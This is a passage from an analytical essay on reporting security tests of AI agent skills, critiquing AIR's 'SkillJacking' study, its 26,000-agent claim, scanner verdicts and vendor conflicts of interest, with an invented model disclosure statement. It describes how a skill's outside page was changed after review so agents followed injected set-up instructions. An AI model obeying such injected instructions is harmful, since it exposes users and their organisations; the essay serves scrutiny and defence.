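That verdict came on 2 May from Gen Agent Trust Hub, one of the scanners on skills.sh. The audit page shows a pass and a "safe" rating, but also labels for command execution, external downloads and prompt injection. So the scanner had detected the kind of behaviour that AIR relied on, and rated it acceptable. Part of the remedy may therefore be stricter ratings or clearer warnings, rather than better detection. The people who could make those changes wouldn't learn this from a summary saying that every scanner missed the skill.

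The claims about scale do depend on the 26,000 figure. They include how far one team can spread a bad skill, how many corporate accounts it can reach and how well an ad works on people who aren't programmers.

By 7 July, skills.sh had counted about 27,500 installs. If all 26,000 of AIR's agents came through that marketplace, about 95 per cent of those installs would have had to run the changed instructions. That is hard to believe, because AIR changed the page only after many people had installed the skill, and some of them probably never used it again. But the counter leaves out people who took the skill straight from the repository or had switched reporting off, so the real number of installs may be much higher. The 26,000 may also be a count of installs, not agents. AIR could settle this by publishing how many distinct email addresses it received, and when the first and last arrived.

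It is also unclear who these users were. AIR aimed its ad at people who aren't programmers, but the skill's text on skills.sh is written for users who understand HTML and programming interfaces and need help with branding. Many of the users may have been developers who found the skill in a popular repository. Without a breakdown by source, the total shows very little about how non-technical people respond to an ad.

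Later summaries have already lost some of the caution. By September, Sequoia Capital was writing of more than 26,000 agents instead of roughly 26,000, and of "every scanner clearing it", although AIR had tested only some scanners.

### Commercial interests

AIR's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, starting with those that help sell its products and that only AIR can verify. The 26,000 figure is one such claim. Reporting the gap between reviewed content and later content also helps AIR's sales, but Trail of Bits had already demonstrated that gap, so AIR's interest hardly matters there.

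Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, also studied their employers' products. They compared scanner results for skills on ClawHub, including results from NVIDIA's SkillSpector. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious (6.8 per cent), while VirusTotal flagged 150. They reported this unflattering result in the abstract and released the data, so anyone can check the count.

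Their interpretation needs more scrutiny than their counts. They argue that the scanners' results differ because the tools are designed to detect different things: VirusTotal mostly detects known malware in files, while SkillSpector flags risky instructions and excessive permissions. This is plausible and fits their data, but it also suits the maker of a scanner that missed most of the malicious skills. ClawHub's verdict can't settle the matter, because the automated review behind it uses the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues plan to have people label some of the disputed skills, which would be a better test, especially if some of those people worked elsewhere.

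Academics benefit from striking results even when they have no product to sell. A marketplace that disputes a figure benefits if the figure is lower, so it should have to show its records, just as a security company should.

A company needs particular care when it compares its own scanner with others. AIR released ScanAir alongside its SkillJacking research, and a scanner will naturally catch an attack its makers have just spent weeks studying. A fair comparison needs new samples, written by someone else after the scanner is finished.

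The report should disclose near the top who paid for the work, which product benefits and whether the authors own shares, so that readers know this before they form a view of the result. Any sales pitch can go on a separate page.

### A model statement

This statement describes an invented test of the Meeting Notes Helper skill from the debriefing message above. It would appear on the same page as the main finding.

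> Example Security paid for this test. We sell a tool that checks skills, so this result may help our sales, and two of the three authors own shares in the company. We wanted to know whether people using their own computers would run a skill after Example Agent 4.2 warned them that its publisher was unknown. If none of 29 installs had run it, we would have reported that the warning may be working. We had already tested the warning on 40 volunteers, and the agent's maker told us that it would redesign the warning if real users ignored it too. Example Market agreed to the test in writing on 12 February 2027. The users did not agree to it, and we did not ask their employers. An outside panel of a security engineer, a specialist in research on people, and a lawyer approved the final files on 19 February, and we changed nothing afterwards. The skill was public from 9 a.m. on 2 March until 4 p.m.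 on 3 March, when it reached our limit of 29 installs. We did not advertise it. Its script displayed an explanation of the test, then sent us a random number, the date and the skill's version. It saved the random number and a copy of the explanation in the skill's own folder. It had no code to read personal files or install software, and our server could only switch it on or off. We saw no side effects in 3,000 private runs on Example Agent 4.2 with two models, but we could have missed problems that affect fewer than about one run in 1,000. We received 14 callbacks. We removed two repeats and three callbacks that came from scanners, which we identified using a list of addresses from Example Market. That leaves nine distinct installs, one of which may be a scanner that we failed to recognise. We don't know how many people they represent, and nine out of 29 is not a rate for all users. An engineer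 at Example University, whom we paid a fixed fee, ran the skill privately and got the same total from our records. Two employees had access to the random numbers, which we deleted with all backups on 2 April. Our server did not store IP addresses, but our hosting company kept connection logs for seven days. We told the national response team about the test on 26 February, and sent our results to the agent's maker and two scanner makers on 5 March. Everyone we name or describe here received a draft on 22 March. The agent's maker plans to change the warning in June. One scanner maker has not replied. Example Market replaced the listing with an explanation on 3 March, and a directory that had copied the listing deleted it on 9 March. Installed copies may remain, but their script stopped working on 10 March. We still control the callback address, and Example University has agreed to take it over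 if we close. We looked for side effects in comments on the listing, messages to Example Market and enquiries to the response team. On 4 March a company's security staff asked the response team about a callback. They had spent about three hours on it, and we have apologised to them. We found nothing else, but we would not have seen a crashed session that nobody reported.

### Questions to ask about other people's tests

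Most reports won't come with a statement like this, so readers will have to ask for the missing parts. An editor who is deciding whether to cover a test could ask:

- What does the headline number count, and who outside the company has seen the records behind it?
- Would the story still be worth running without that number?
- Who heard about the test before the press did, and what did they reply?
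- Which of the company's products would benefit from the coverage?

A marketplace has records that the press doesn't, and it may have to clean up. Its staff should ask:

- Did anyone here agree to this test, and does the published version match what they agreed to?
- Which accounts and listings did the team use, including any that the report leaves out?
- Do our install records fit the published count?
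- Which copies are still available, and can we contact the accounts that installed them?

A buyer who has seen the test in a sales presentation should ask:

- Does the attack work with the permissions that our agents have?
- Can the product catch a new sample that its maker has never seen?
- What could we do about this attack without buying anything?

The Hacker News partly answers the buyer's last question. It recommends installing skills from a single source the company controls, rechecking them after any change, fixing each skill at a known version and giving agents as few permissions as possible. Fixing the version wouldn't have stopped AIR, because only the outside page changed. A company would also have to stop its agents from following set-up instructions on websites it hasn't approved. The seller should be able to explain what its product adds to these measures.
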